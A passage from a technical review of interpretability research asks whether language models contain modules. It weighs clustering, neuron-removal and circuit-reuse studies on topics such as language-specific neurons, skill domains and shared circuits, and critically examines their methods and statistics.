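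A harder test would use artificial data in which the neurons have the same correlations as in the real model but vary smoothly, without clusters. If the method scored just as well on such data, the boundaries would come from the method. It would also be useful to run an untrained network on the same texts, since some of the structure may come from the texts. This is a serious possibility because Yu and colleagues drew their texts from seven categories and discarded any that fitted more than one. Ablating the programming module would show whether the model gets worse at programming and little else.

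The paper has none of these controls. It compares the method only with other clustering methods, which also divide any data they are given into clusters. Lange and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the modularity index, whose chance baseline comes from random graph theory and may not suit groups of similar neurons.

Untrained networks can look organised. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, selected the neurons in Mistral 7B, an open language model, that were most active on a given kind of text relative to text in general. They measured how much the selections for different kinds of text overlapped. A copy of the model with random weights showed a broadly similar pattern of overlaps, probably because related texts share many words, and the same words activate the same neurons even when the weights are random. With training, related collections,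 such as two sets of medical papers, kept or increased their overlap, while many unrelated ones lost theirs. The selected neurons were also more concentrated in MoEfication clusters in the trained model than in the random copy, mainly in early and late layers.

### Clusters of features

If functions occupy patterns across many neurons, as in the eight-neuron network, clusters of sparse-autoencoder features might separate them where clusters of neurons fail.

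In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) took about 16,000 features from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and counted how often each pair of features was active in the same block of 256 tokens. They converted the counts into correlations and applied spectral clustering. With two clusters, which they call lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long-form scientific papers.

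The researchers also found that features in the same lobe point in similar directions, even though the clustering had not used direction. A classifier predicted a feature's lobe from its direction with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above the result for random directions. A second test, which compared the lobes with clusters based on direction alone, gave a gap of 954 standard deviations. These results are very strong evidence that features that are active together also point in similar directions. They don't show that the lobes are separate groups, because a continuous range of features would pass both tests and the researchers chose the number of lobes.

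Features that vary together may cover a continuous range of meanings. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) compares groups of features to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each respond to one small region of an animal's surroundings. Place cells with neighbouring regions are active together, but they are not a module for that part of the surroundings. The full set of cells covers a continuous space. If the same is true of features, a boundary between two clusters is as arbitrary as the boundaries in the temperature example.

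Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, used a more selective method that leaves out most features. They also studied Gemma 2 2B, but with one short prompt at a time, such as a question about the capital of China. They linked features in neighbouring layers if their activities had a correlation above 0.9 across the tokens of the prompt, and dropped features that are active in many contexts. This left a handful of connected groups, two or three of which strongly affected the answer. One typically stood for the country and another for the relation, such as "capital" or "language".

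They then tested the groups by intervening on them. When they switched off the China group and amplified the Nigeria group, the model answered a question about China's language with "English". The table shows how often such swaps produced the intended answer.

| Swap | Country facts | Word translation | Changes to verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept (China to Nigeria) | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation (capital to language) | 93% | 98% | 23% |
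| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The country results are good evidence of reuse, since the China groups from questions about capitals and currencies were identical and the swaps also worked in prompts with different wording. The evidence from the verb tasks is much weaker, since swapping in the relation for synonyms, antonyms or the past tense never worked. Deng and colleagues also had to combine several groups by hand for translation and verbs, because single groups did not have clear effects.

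The correlations are weak evidence. In a prompt of about 30 words, any two features that are active only at the word "China" have a correlation close to 1, whatever they do. The China group may therefore be little more than a list of the features active at that word. The evidence that the group matters comes from the swaps.

### Active neurons and influential neurons

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) compared grouping neurons by activity with grouping them by influence. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on ten million prompts. For each prompt, they took the five neurons per layer with the largest influence on the predicted token, estimated as activity times gradient. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected from their individual frequencies, then divided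 the resulting graph into communities of up to 128 neurons.

A community passed if, on new prompts, removing it from some of its layers changed the prediction substantially, and keeping it while removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers left the prediction almost intact. Some community passed in at least one layer for 10.3 percent of prompts, and across at least twelve layers for 3.3 percent. One community of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an".

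In a smaller comparison, they built communities in different ways and counted the prompts for which some community passed:

| How the neurons were chosen | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activity × gradient | 9.9% |
| Gradient only | 6.3% |
| Activity only | 2.7% |
| Activity × gradient, then shuffled between communities | 2.9% |

Communities based on activity alone did no better than shuffled ones, although the shuffled ones had the advantage of containing neurons already chosen for their influence. The comparison still suggests that the most active neurons are often not the ones that determine the next token. Similarly, Lange and colleagues found that upstream and downstream clusters differ. The comparison doesn't directly test the modules of Yu and colleagues, which are far larger and concern whole texts.

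The results are also evidence against assigning each neuron to a single group. Shilov and colleagues divided the network at six levels of detail, and at each level a neuron could belong to only one community. The best single division explained 5.7 percent of prompts, and all six together explained 10.3 percent. They note that a neuron may take part in several mechanisms, so a strict division can separate neurons that work together.

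Few of the communities that passed resemble modules for topics. According to a language model that sorted them by function, 42 percent completed common phrases such as "each other", and 20 percent adjusted the probability of particular words, mostly by lowering it. Only 9 percent made the vocabulary of a topic such as football or abstract algebra more likely, and these accounted for 3 percent of the explained prompts.

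## Evidence from removal: do subjects and skills have neurons of their own?

The most active neurons are often not the most influential, so a stricter test for modules is to interfere with a group of neurons and see which abilities suffer. Two studies from August 2026 did this on a large scale, and their conclusions seem incompatible. One found largely separate neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The other found separate neurons for languages and computer code but none for academic subjects.

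### Forty-six tasks in four domains

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) takes its four domains from neuroscience. In the human brain, different networks support language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and logic), reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about other people's minds. The researchers tested six open models, with 24 to 123 billion weights, on 8 language tasks, 20 formal tasks, 9 physical tasks and 9 social tasks.

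Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly and have different correct answers. In an arithmetic pair, "86 + 15 =" becomes "86 + 16 =". In a social pair, Ali has either won or lost a competition, and the model has to say how Ali feels. Han and colleagues used attribution patching to estimate how much each neuron's activity, just before the answer, helps the model answer the first prompt correctly. For each task, they kept the top 0.1 percent of neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model). The average Jaccard overlap was 12.9 percent between tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent between tasks in different domains.

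They then took the top neurons for one task and patched them while the model performed another, replacing their activity with their activity on the other prompt in the pair. In the arithmetic example, the selected neurons would behave as if the model had read "86 + 16 =". This activation patching lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were not. They left out each task's effect on itself, so the experiment concerns domains and doesn't test how consistent or specific a single task's circuit is.

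| Domain of the selected neurons | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy loss within the domain (points) | Accuracy loss in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The overall averages mostly reflect formal reasoning, because about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs consist of two formal tasks. If each domain counted equally, the average loss within domains would be 19.1 points. The effect for social reasoning was not statistically significant. The evidence is strongest for language, which showed a double dissociation from reasoning. Interfering with language neurons hardly affected the other domains, and interfering with the other domains' neurons lowered accuracy on language tasks by only 0.4 points.

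Han and colleagues also sorted the tasks into four groups using only the overlaps between their neurons. The groups closely matched the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is expected from random grouping. This is evidence for the boundaries between the domains, but weaker evidence that there are four of them, because the researchers set the number of groups to four.

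The damage depends heavily on the type of interference. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the activity of formal-reasoning neurons, which gives the rest of the model misleading information, lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.9 points. Setting that activity to zero lowered it by only 6.2 points. Across the four domains, zeroing lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 points within the domain and by at most 1.3 points elsewhere. The damage is still selective, but the model can mostly do without these neurons.

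### How distinct are the sets?

To judge an overlap of 3.0 percent, we need to know what chance would produce. If two random sets each contain a fraction p of all neurons, they share a fraction p² and together cover 2p − p². The expected Jaccard overlap is therefore

p² ÷ (2p − p²) = p ÷ (2 − p)

With p = 0.001, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.05 percent. Han and colleagues rescaled their overlaps for one diagram, but the percentages they report are raw and can be compared directly with this figure. The overlap is about 60 times the chance level between domains and about 260 times within them.

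If each set contained 2,000 neurons, two random sets would share about two, two tasks in different domains about 117, and two tasks in the same domain about 457. Han and colleagues describe the neurons for different domains as "largely distinct", which is fair, since about 94 percent of one task's top neurons are not among the other's. But two tasks in the same domain also differ in about 77 percent of their top neurons. The four domains therefore look more like clusters of tasks whose top neurons partly overlap than like four fixed populations of neurons.

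The baseline from random sets drawn from the whole network is also slightly too low, because the top neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the middle and later layers. If they all came from the same third of the network, the overlap expected by chance would be about 0.15 percent. That is still far below 3.0 percent, so tasks in different domains share some of their most important neurons.

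The contrast also depends on how many neurons count as important:

| Neurons selected per task | Chance overlap | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Ratio of within to between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.025% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

At 5 percent, the sets for different domains overlap almost as much as sets for the same domain. Interfering with the larger sets in Qwen2.5-32B lowered accuracy by 43.0 points in their own domains and 16.6 points in others. The most influential neurons are quite specialised, but the next most influential are much less so, and these figures show no natural cutoff between them.

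### Do shared words explain the domains?

Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words, such as numbers in arithmetic tasks and words about people and feelings in social tasks. Seven of the nine physical tasks even use the same template, which includes two solved examples. Han and colleagues used two controls to test whether such similarities could produce the result.

One control was GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, which could do the language tasks but almost none of the others. Overlap within domains was still 2.67 times the overlap between domains, but mainly because of the language tasks. Without them, the ratio fell to 1.57, which was borderline significant statistically. The prompts and the method therefore do not automatically produce the domains. But GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both prompts in a pair, so attribution patching had little to detect. The control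 does not show what would happen in a model that tracks the relevant words well but reasons badly.

The other control compared the neuron overlaps with the similarity of the prompts. Grouping tasks by the similarity of their text gave an adjusted Rand index of at most 0.39, against 0.78 for grouping them by neurons. The 0.39 came from SBERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors that reflect their meaning. Han and colleagues also estimated how much sharing a domain adds to the overlap between two tasks after controlling for prompt similarity. The increase was 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations with three simpler measures of similarity, and only 0.14 with SBERT. The increase with SBERT was still statistically significant, but much of what the domains predict about overlap can also be predicted from the meaning of the prompts.

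Neither control rules out an effect of the answers. The researchers measured neurons at the last position before the answer, and they calculated similarity from the prompts alone. Most arithmetic tasks end in a number, so neurons that help the model choose between numbers could appear in many formal circuits, even if the calculations happen elsewhere. Tasks that require the same calculation but different kinds of answer would help separate these possibilities.

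### Are there neurons for academic subjects?

The study with the opposite result, *Decodable But Not Detachable*, selects neurons by activity instead of influence. For each neuron, the researchers calculated the share of its activity that belongs to each domain:

share for domain d = (average absolute activity on d) ÷ (sum of the average absolute activities on all domains)

The researchers compared four domains at a time, so a neuron with no preference has a share of 25 percent for each. A neuron with average activities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 has a share of 60 percent for the first domain. The researchers counted any share above 60 percent as a strong preference.

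Before looking for selective neurons, they excluded the 0.1 percent of neurons with the highest average activity over all domains. Some such neurons are necessary for almost everything a model does. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified 90 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, counting channels in attention heads as neurons, that were highly active on very different kinds of prompts. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's scores to zero on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual problems, whereas removing 90 random neurons had little effect. If a set of supposed biology neurons contained a few of these, removing the set would impair the model's performance on everything else as well as biology.

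The researchers applied the share measure to three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. They first divided exam questions into four subject groups: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. None of the 939,008 neurons had a share above 60 percent for any group, and 99 percent had shares below 39 percent, even though a probe could classify the questions by group. When the four domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, between 0.65 and 1.14 percent of each model's neurons had a share above 60 percent.

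To find out whether the models need these neurons, the researchers took the 2 percent of neurons with the highest shares for a domain, set them to zero and tested the model on all four domains. They subtracted the effect of removing a random set of the same size:

damage to d from removing the neurons of c = (loss on d without the neurons of c) − (loss on d without random neurons)

The results form a matrix with a row for each set of removed neurons and a column for each tested domain. If every domain has its own neurons, the numbers on the diagonal, where c = d, should be large and the others close to zero. The table gives the range of averages over the three models.

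| Domains | Average damage on the diagonal | Average damage off the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects (accuracy) | 12.1 to 18.1 points | 3.1 to 7.6 points |
| Languages and code (prediction loss) | 1.82 to 3.37 nats | −0.06 to 0.01 nats |

An increase in loss of 1.82 nats means the model gives the correct next token about a sixth of its former probability on average, and an increase of 3.37 nats means about a twenty-ninth. The separation between languages is very sharp. Removing the Chinese neurons from Mistral-7B increased its loss by 8.58 nats on Chinese text and only 0.013 nats on English text.

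Removing an academic subject's neurons did, on average, two to four times as much damage to that subject as to the others, which suggests that the damage was not flat, as the researchers describe it. They state that the ratio did not exceed 2.4 in any model, but this cannot be right if the reported ranges are correct. The model with the lowest average damage to other subjects, 3.1 points, must have averaged at least 12.1 points of damage to the targeted subject, a ratio of at least 3.9. The 2.4 figure may come from dividing the two highest averages, 18.1 by 7.6. Han and colleagues found a ratio of 3.9 for physical reasoning and counted it as evidence of modularity.

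One group of questions may account for much of this difference. The researchers report that removing the neurons for elementary science damaged every subject, while removing the neurons for any of the other three groups damaged that group's subject about as much as the others. The elementary science questions came from two science tests, whereas all the other questions came from MMLU, so the neurons selected for this group could reflect the style of those tests as much as their subject. Subject neurons in these models are at best weak, but the experiment does not rule them out.

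The researchers also cite the very small overlap between the neuron sets as evidence for separate language modules, but this is much weaker evidence than the removal results. No two language sets had a Jaccard overlap above 0.3 percent, while two random sets, each with 2 percent of the neurons, would overlap by about 1 percent. A low overlap is likely anyway, because a neuron's shares must add up to 100 percent, so a high share for one domain leaves less for the others. The subject sets were almost as separate, with a maximum overlap of 1.6 percent, even though the researchers concluded that subjects have no modules.

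### When a neuron's preference matters

The search for language neurons had begun a few years earlier. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, measured how often each neuron is active in each language and rescaled these frequencies to add up to 1. They then calculated the entropy of the result, which is low if the neuron is active mainly in one or two languages:

entropy = − sum over languages of (rescaled frequency × its logarithm)

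A neuron that is active on 80 percent of Chinese tokens and 10 percent of tokens in each of two other languages has an entropy of 0.64, compared with 1.10 for a neuron equally active in all three. Tang and colleagues selected the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy and removed those for one language at a time. This mainly made the model worse at predicting text in that language. They also had GPT-4 score the Chinese answers of the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on a scale from 1 to 10. Removing the Chinese neurons lowered the average score from 4.30 to 2.46, while removing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18.

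The separation was weaker for related languages. Removing the French neurons lowered the Spanish score from 3.51 to 2.29, and Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their neurons, perhaps because they have written characters in common. Most language-specific neurons were in the first few and last few layers. Tang and colleagues suggest that the early layers convert different languages into a common form and the late layers convert the result back into words of a particular language. But in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated only in the final layers.

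Other experiments point to a shared core. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) identifies weights in a model that are important for all three languages studied. Setting these weights to zero made the model far worse at predicting text in general, while removing the weights specific to one language did more selective harm.

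Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, questioned whether neurons that prefer a language are necessary for it. They compared Tang and colleagues' method with their own, which is based on *relevance*. Relevance is calculated by tracing the model's output back through the network and crediting each neuron with part of it. Their method selects neurons whose relevance in one language is concentrated in a few texts. They then removed the same number of neurons chosen by each method from a 7-billion-weight Llama 2. The table shows the results for Vietnamese, as percentages of correct answers on three multiple-choice tests.

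| Neurons removed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Vietnamese, selected by activity | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| Vietnamese, selected by relevance | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Random | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |

Removing the neurons selected by activity barely changed scores on these tests, while removing those selected by relevance had a larger effect. But removing the second group also lowered the English score by more than 10 points, so those neurons are not used only for Vietnamese. For Chinese, removing neurons selected by relevance did less damage than removing random ones. All three tests have four options per question, so guessing gives about 25 percent, and the model had little accuracy above that to lose in Chinese or Vietnamese.

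Part of the disagreement with Tang and colleagues may come from what each test requires. A model that can no longer write Chinese may still understand a Chinese question well enough to choose an answer. This doesn't explain everything, because when Le and Li had a chat version of the model write its answers, removing the Chinese neurons selected by activity lowered its Chinese score only from 6.83 to 6.73. The effect of removing such neurons seems to depend on the model as well as the test.

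Similar results exist outside language. *MMNeuron* (2024) finds neurons in image question-answering models that are more active on particular kinds of image, such as documents. Switching them off changed the last layer's activations considerably but had little effect on accuracy. In one of the models, accuracy on documents fell by at most 2.2 points.

### Why the two studies disagree

Han and colleagues selected neurons by their influence on the answer, whereas *Decodable But Not Detachable* uses their average activity. An average over a whole text can hide a highly specific neuron. Suppose a neuron's activity is 5 on one biology token in a hundred and 0.1 on every other token. Its average is 0.149 in biology and 0.1 in each of three other subjects, so biology's share is only 33 percent, far below the 60 percent mark. Attribution patching could still detect the neuron if the answer depended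 on that one token.

The studies also divide knowledge differently. Han and colleagues' domains are skills, such as calculating a sum or inferring an emotion, and the two prompts in a pair differ only in a detail that the model needs the skill to process. Academic subjects involve many skills. The quantitative group includes algebra, physics and formal logic, and biology questions may require recalling a fact, reading a description or reasoning about a cause. A model could have neurons for several of these skills without having neurons for biology.

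Finally, Han and colleagues' smallest capable model has 24 billion weights, while the largest in *Decodable But Not Detachable* has 7 billion. Separate neurons for skills might develop only in larger or better-trained models. The GPT-2 result fits this idea, but it is weak evidence about models with several billion weights because GPT-2 is so small and so poor at the reasoning tasks.

Other studies suggest that how neurons are selected matters more than size. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (2024) maps influential neurons in a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and finds visible regions for academic subjects in the middle layers, with less distinct regions for languages. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, although a map of neurons does not show what happens when they are removed.

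Zhou and colleagues' measure of a neuron's contribution distinguished medicine, mathematics and other kinds of text. They also removed the top 10 percent of neurons for one kind of text from six mixture-of-experts models. Without the code neurons, the models solved at most 0.4 percent of the problems on two programming tests. Without the mathematics neurons, they solved at most about 1 percent of the school problems in GSM8K, a standard test. Removing the same number of neurons at random never lowered any test score by more than 16 points. Removing medical neurons lowered accuracy on questions about medical research by 5 to 38 points in five of the six models.

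The models clearly need these neurons, but Zhou and colleagues tested each set only on matching tasks. The sets also include neurons that rank highly for several kinds of text, so removing a set may well damage other abilities too. Testing the removal of each set on every kind of task would help settle whether medicine has neurons of its own.

Swapping the methods would resolve the disagreement more directly. Researchers could use attribution patching on the exam questions in the three smaller models to see whether subject neurons appear when they select neurons by influence. They could also apply the share measure to Han and colleagues' tasks in the larger models. If skills separated there too, the choice of domains or the size of the models would explain more of the disagreement than the choice of measure.

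### Code and mathematics

Despite their differences, both studies found that code and mathematics share neurons. *Decodable But Not Detachable* removed the neurons for each language, and those for code, before giving the models 150 problems from GSM8K. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Neurons removed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
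| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Removing the code neurons lowered scores by 16 to 24 points more than removing random ones. Although the problems are written in English, all three models relied more on their code neurons than on their English ones to solve them. With 150 problems, each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points, so the effect of the code neurons is well beyond chance, but most of the smaller differences are not. One exception is Llama's 10-point drop without its Chinese neurons. The researchers suggest that Llama learned more mathematics from Chinese text than the other models did, but they have no direct evidence about its training data.

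Han and colleagues' grouping by neuron overlap also put mathematics and code largely together. Both belong to the formal domain because, in humans, understanding code relies on the same brain network as mathematics and logic. Some of this overlap is expected, since many of the code tasks ask for the output of a short program that does arithmetic. The GSM8K result is more informative because the researchers identified the code neurons using ordinary programming problems and tested them on mathematical word problems.

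An earlier experiment complicates the connection between code and mathematics. When Pochinkov and colleagues removed code neurons from Mistral 7B, the model's score on abstract algebra questions rose to 118 percent of the original. Multiple-choice scores for a single subject are noisy, so the increase may be chance. Alternatively, code may share neurons with step-by-step calculation but not with mathematics as a whole, since abstract algebra is mostly definitions and proofs.

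### Why would modules form?

Han and colleagues see the resemblance between language models and brains as a sign that modularity is a general principle of intelligent systems. They compare it to convergent evolution. Birds and bats evolved wings separately, which suggests that wings are a good solution for flying. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, so one traditional explanation for its specialised regions is that they save energy by keeping most neurons inactive. Training does not penalise a language model for having many active neurons, so if similar modules form there, saving energy can't be the only reason for them.

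Their alternative explanation is that modularity reduces interference. The end of a detective novel may require language, logic, physical reasoning and an understanding of motives at the same time, and separate neurons would keep these computations from disturbing one another. Separate neurons would also make training on one skill less likely to overwrite another. This explanation is plausible, but Han and colleagues did not vary the amount of interference to see whether modularity changed.

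The comparison with the brain is also indirect. The study contains no brain recordings, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested many of their tasks against brain activity. They assigned those tasks to brain networks according to what each network is generally known to do. The result shows that models group tasks roughly as neuroscientists would, but not that the brain and the model divide up the work within a task in the same way.

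*Decodable But Not Detachable* offers a different explanation, that modules form only where kinds of training text differ in the tokens they use. Chinese, English and code use largely different tokens, so training on Chinese mostly changes weights that English does not need. Biology and physics questions share most of their words and grammar, so training on either changes many of the same weights.

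Experiments with artificial languages provide good evidence that tokens can have this effect. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) describes how to clone a language by giving the model a second copy of its vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a word with the number 120 in the original has the number 50,120 in the clone. The two languages then have the same grammar and meaning but share no tokens. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a model trained on two such copies of English keeps its knowledge of them strongly separated. The separation was much weaker, but did not disappear, when both copies of each word started training with the same vector.

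Writing systems have a similar effect in real languages. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, used Tang and colleagues' method to find the neurons for languages such as Hindi, then repeated the search with the same sentences in the Latin alphabet. The two sets usually had a Jaccard overlap below 0.3, and the neurons for the converted text had almost no overlap with those for English. Shuffling the words within sentences changed the sets much less. An apparent Hindi module may therefore be largely a module for Hindi script. In their removal experiments, however, the models' output depended most on neurons that responded similarly to the original and altered text, which suggests that much of the essential computation is shared.

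When Zhou and colleagues repeated their comparison using only the 6 to 11 tokens that occurred in every text sample, 74 to 91 percent of the difference between same-domain and cross-domain overlap remained. The neurons used for a token therefore depend on the text around it, not only on the token itself. The surrounding tokens still differ between domains, however, so they could still explain the remaining difference. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports that many neurons important for text about a particular culture are largely independent of the neurons for its language, although such texts also contain distinctive names and places.

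Han and colleagues' arithmetic tasks offer a more direct comparison, since they present the same calculations in digits and in English words. They report that arithmetic tasks in different formats rely on the same neurons. If tokens alone determined the modules, arithmetic in words should share more neurons with other English tasks than with arithmetic in digits. But their models were trained on huge numbers of texts that link "seven" with "7", while a model trained on two cloned languages sees no such links. Separate tokens may produce separate modules only when the training data does little to link them.

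Researchers could test the two explanations by training a model from scratch on two skills, such as adding and sorting numbers, in two vocabularies with no tokens in common. Each skill would appear equally often in each vocabulary, and no text would mix the vocabularies. Removing a group of neurons should damage both skills in one vocabulary if token separation determines the modules, or one skill in both vocabularies if modules form to keep different computations apart. Researchers could then add texts that translate between the vocabularies and measure how many are needed before the neurons for a skill merge. The cloned-language experiments can't separate the two explanations because they vary only the vocabulary, and Han and colleagues' study can't because it used finished models whose training data they did not control.

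## Evidence from circuits: do different tasks reuse the same parts?

When two tasks depend on the same part of a network, that part may do the same job in both or a different job in each. Removing the part is often not enough to tell which, because performance on both tasks drops either way. Researchers therefore also work out what each part contributes to each task and compare the resulting circuits.

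### Two conditions in one task

Reuse would be easier if a network that learns a complex task kept the steps separate. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) used an odd-one-out puzzle to test whether networks do this. Each puzzle had four images, each showing two shapes. In three images, one shape was inside the other and touching it, and the network had to pick the image that broke this rule. It could learn "inside" and "touching" as separate conditions, or learn to recognise only the combination.

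After training, the researchers froze the weights and searched for a small subset that could detect "inside" regardless of "touching". They did this by learning a mask that keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. They then tested the subset alone, and the network without it, on puzzles where the odd image failed only one condition. If the network handles the conditions separately, the "inside" subset should do better on puzzles about "inside", and the rest of the network on puzzles about "touching".

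This was the general pattern in ResNet50, an image classifier, and in BERT-Small, a small language model that solved similar puzzles about grammar. But the separation was often incomplete. In a task that combined touching with number, a small, separable part of ResNet50 handled touching, while the processing of number was spread more widely across the network.

A search over masks can find a subnetwork that seems to do a job even in a network with random weights, so the researchers also ran the search on untrained networks. Three of their results, including the one for number, did not differ significantly from this control. BERT-Small separated its conditions more reliably when it started from pretrained weights, but pretraining did not have this effect for images.

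Lepori, Serre and Pavlick had to choose the conditions in advance and looked for each one within a single task. A network may keep its steps separate without reusing them in other tasks. As Lepori and colleagues note, Csordás and colleagues had found that the weights a network needs for one part of a set of commands or mathematics problems often fail on other parts.

### One circuit in two tasks

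*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found stronger signs of reuse between two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads. In one task, the model completes a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to", where the answer is "Anna". In the other, it reads a list of three coloured objects and has to name the colour of one.

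They traced the circuits with *path patching*, a form of activation patching that replaces a head's activity only on its way to chosen later parts. Starting with the heads that affect the answer directly, they worked backwards and found similar steps in both tasks:

| Step | Names | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Find a repetition | Early heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice | Mostly the same heads detect that the object in the question is also in the list |
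| Pass it on | *Inhibition heads* signal which name to avoid | *Content gatherer heads* signal which object the question is about |
| Copy the answer | *Mover heads* copy the other name | Mostly the same mover heads copy the object's colour |

Of the 32 heads in at least one circuit, 25 (78 percent) were in both. Random sets of the same size would overlap by about 4 percent. Only the name circuit used the three inhibition heads and a *negative mover head*, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Only the colour circuit used the three content gatherers.

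GPT-2 Medium chose the right colour only 49.6 percent of the time. Its inhibition heads were active in this task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 percent.

The gain itself is weak evidence of reuse, because the researchers supplied the information about which colours were wrong. The effect on the mover heads is more informative. Changing the inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5 percent and made the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours, just as they attend less to the repeated name in the other task. The connection between the two types of head therefore worked the same way in a task where the model normally makes poor use of it.

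The figure of 78 percent is probably not typical, since Merullo and colleagues chose two tasks they expected to require similar steps. They also studied a task where the model completes a sentence with a year later than a given one. The circuit for this task has 18 components, of which only four were also in the colour circuit and three in the name circuit. Most of the computation for this task happened in MLP blocks, which were left out of the comparison of names and colours because the researchers patched only attention heads in those two tasks.

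### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani included MLP blocks and used a more varied set of tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the name task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. Their five models each have 2.6 to 4 billion weights.

For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they ranked all units by attribution patching and took the top 10 percent as the circuit for that example. The task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of these example circuits. They then measured how well the task's circuit covers the individual examples:

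reuse = average over examples of (units in both the example's circuit and the task's circuit ÷ units in the example's circuit)

If each example circuit has 70 components and 62 of them are also in the task's circuit, the result is 62/70, or 88.6 percent. This measures reuse across examples of one task rather than across tasks, so "recurrence" is a clearer name for it here.

A circuit could recur in every example of a task simply because the model needs it for everything. The researchers therefore compared the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the damage from removing the circuits of the other five tasks:

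specificity gap for task A = (accuracy lost on A without A's circuit) − (average accuracy lost on A without another task's circuit)

If the score on addition drops 60 points when its own circuit is removed and an average of 55 points when another task's circuit is removed, the gap is 5 points. A gap of zero means a task's own circuit matters no more to it than other tasks' circuits do.

They used two versions of attribution patching. One uses averaged gradients, and the other, relevance patching, replaces the gradient with a relevance score. The table gives the median recurrence and the averages of the other measures. "Extra damage" is the accuracy lost beyond what is lost by removing a random set, as a share of the original accuracy.

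| Units and method | Recurrence | Extra damage | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, averaged gradients | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 points |
| Components, relevance | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, averaged gradients | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, relevance | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 points |

Component circuits contain much the same components across most examples of a task, but they aren't specific to that task, since removing another task's circuit does about as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits are specific to their task but vary between examples. About 96 percent of the neurons that matter in a typical example appear in fewer than half of the others. The few that do recur are still important. None would appear in half of the example circuits if those circuits were random, and removing them reduces the models' accuracy by about half, beyond the effect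 of removing a random set.

The researchers also removed only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. For most tasks, this damaged other tasks at least as much as the task itself. Addition is a partial exception among the component circuits, because the removal eliminated 95 percent of the accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks.

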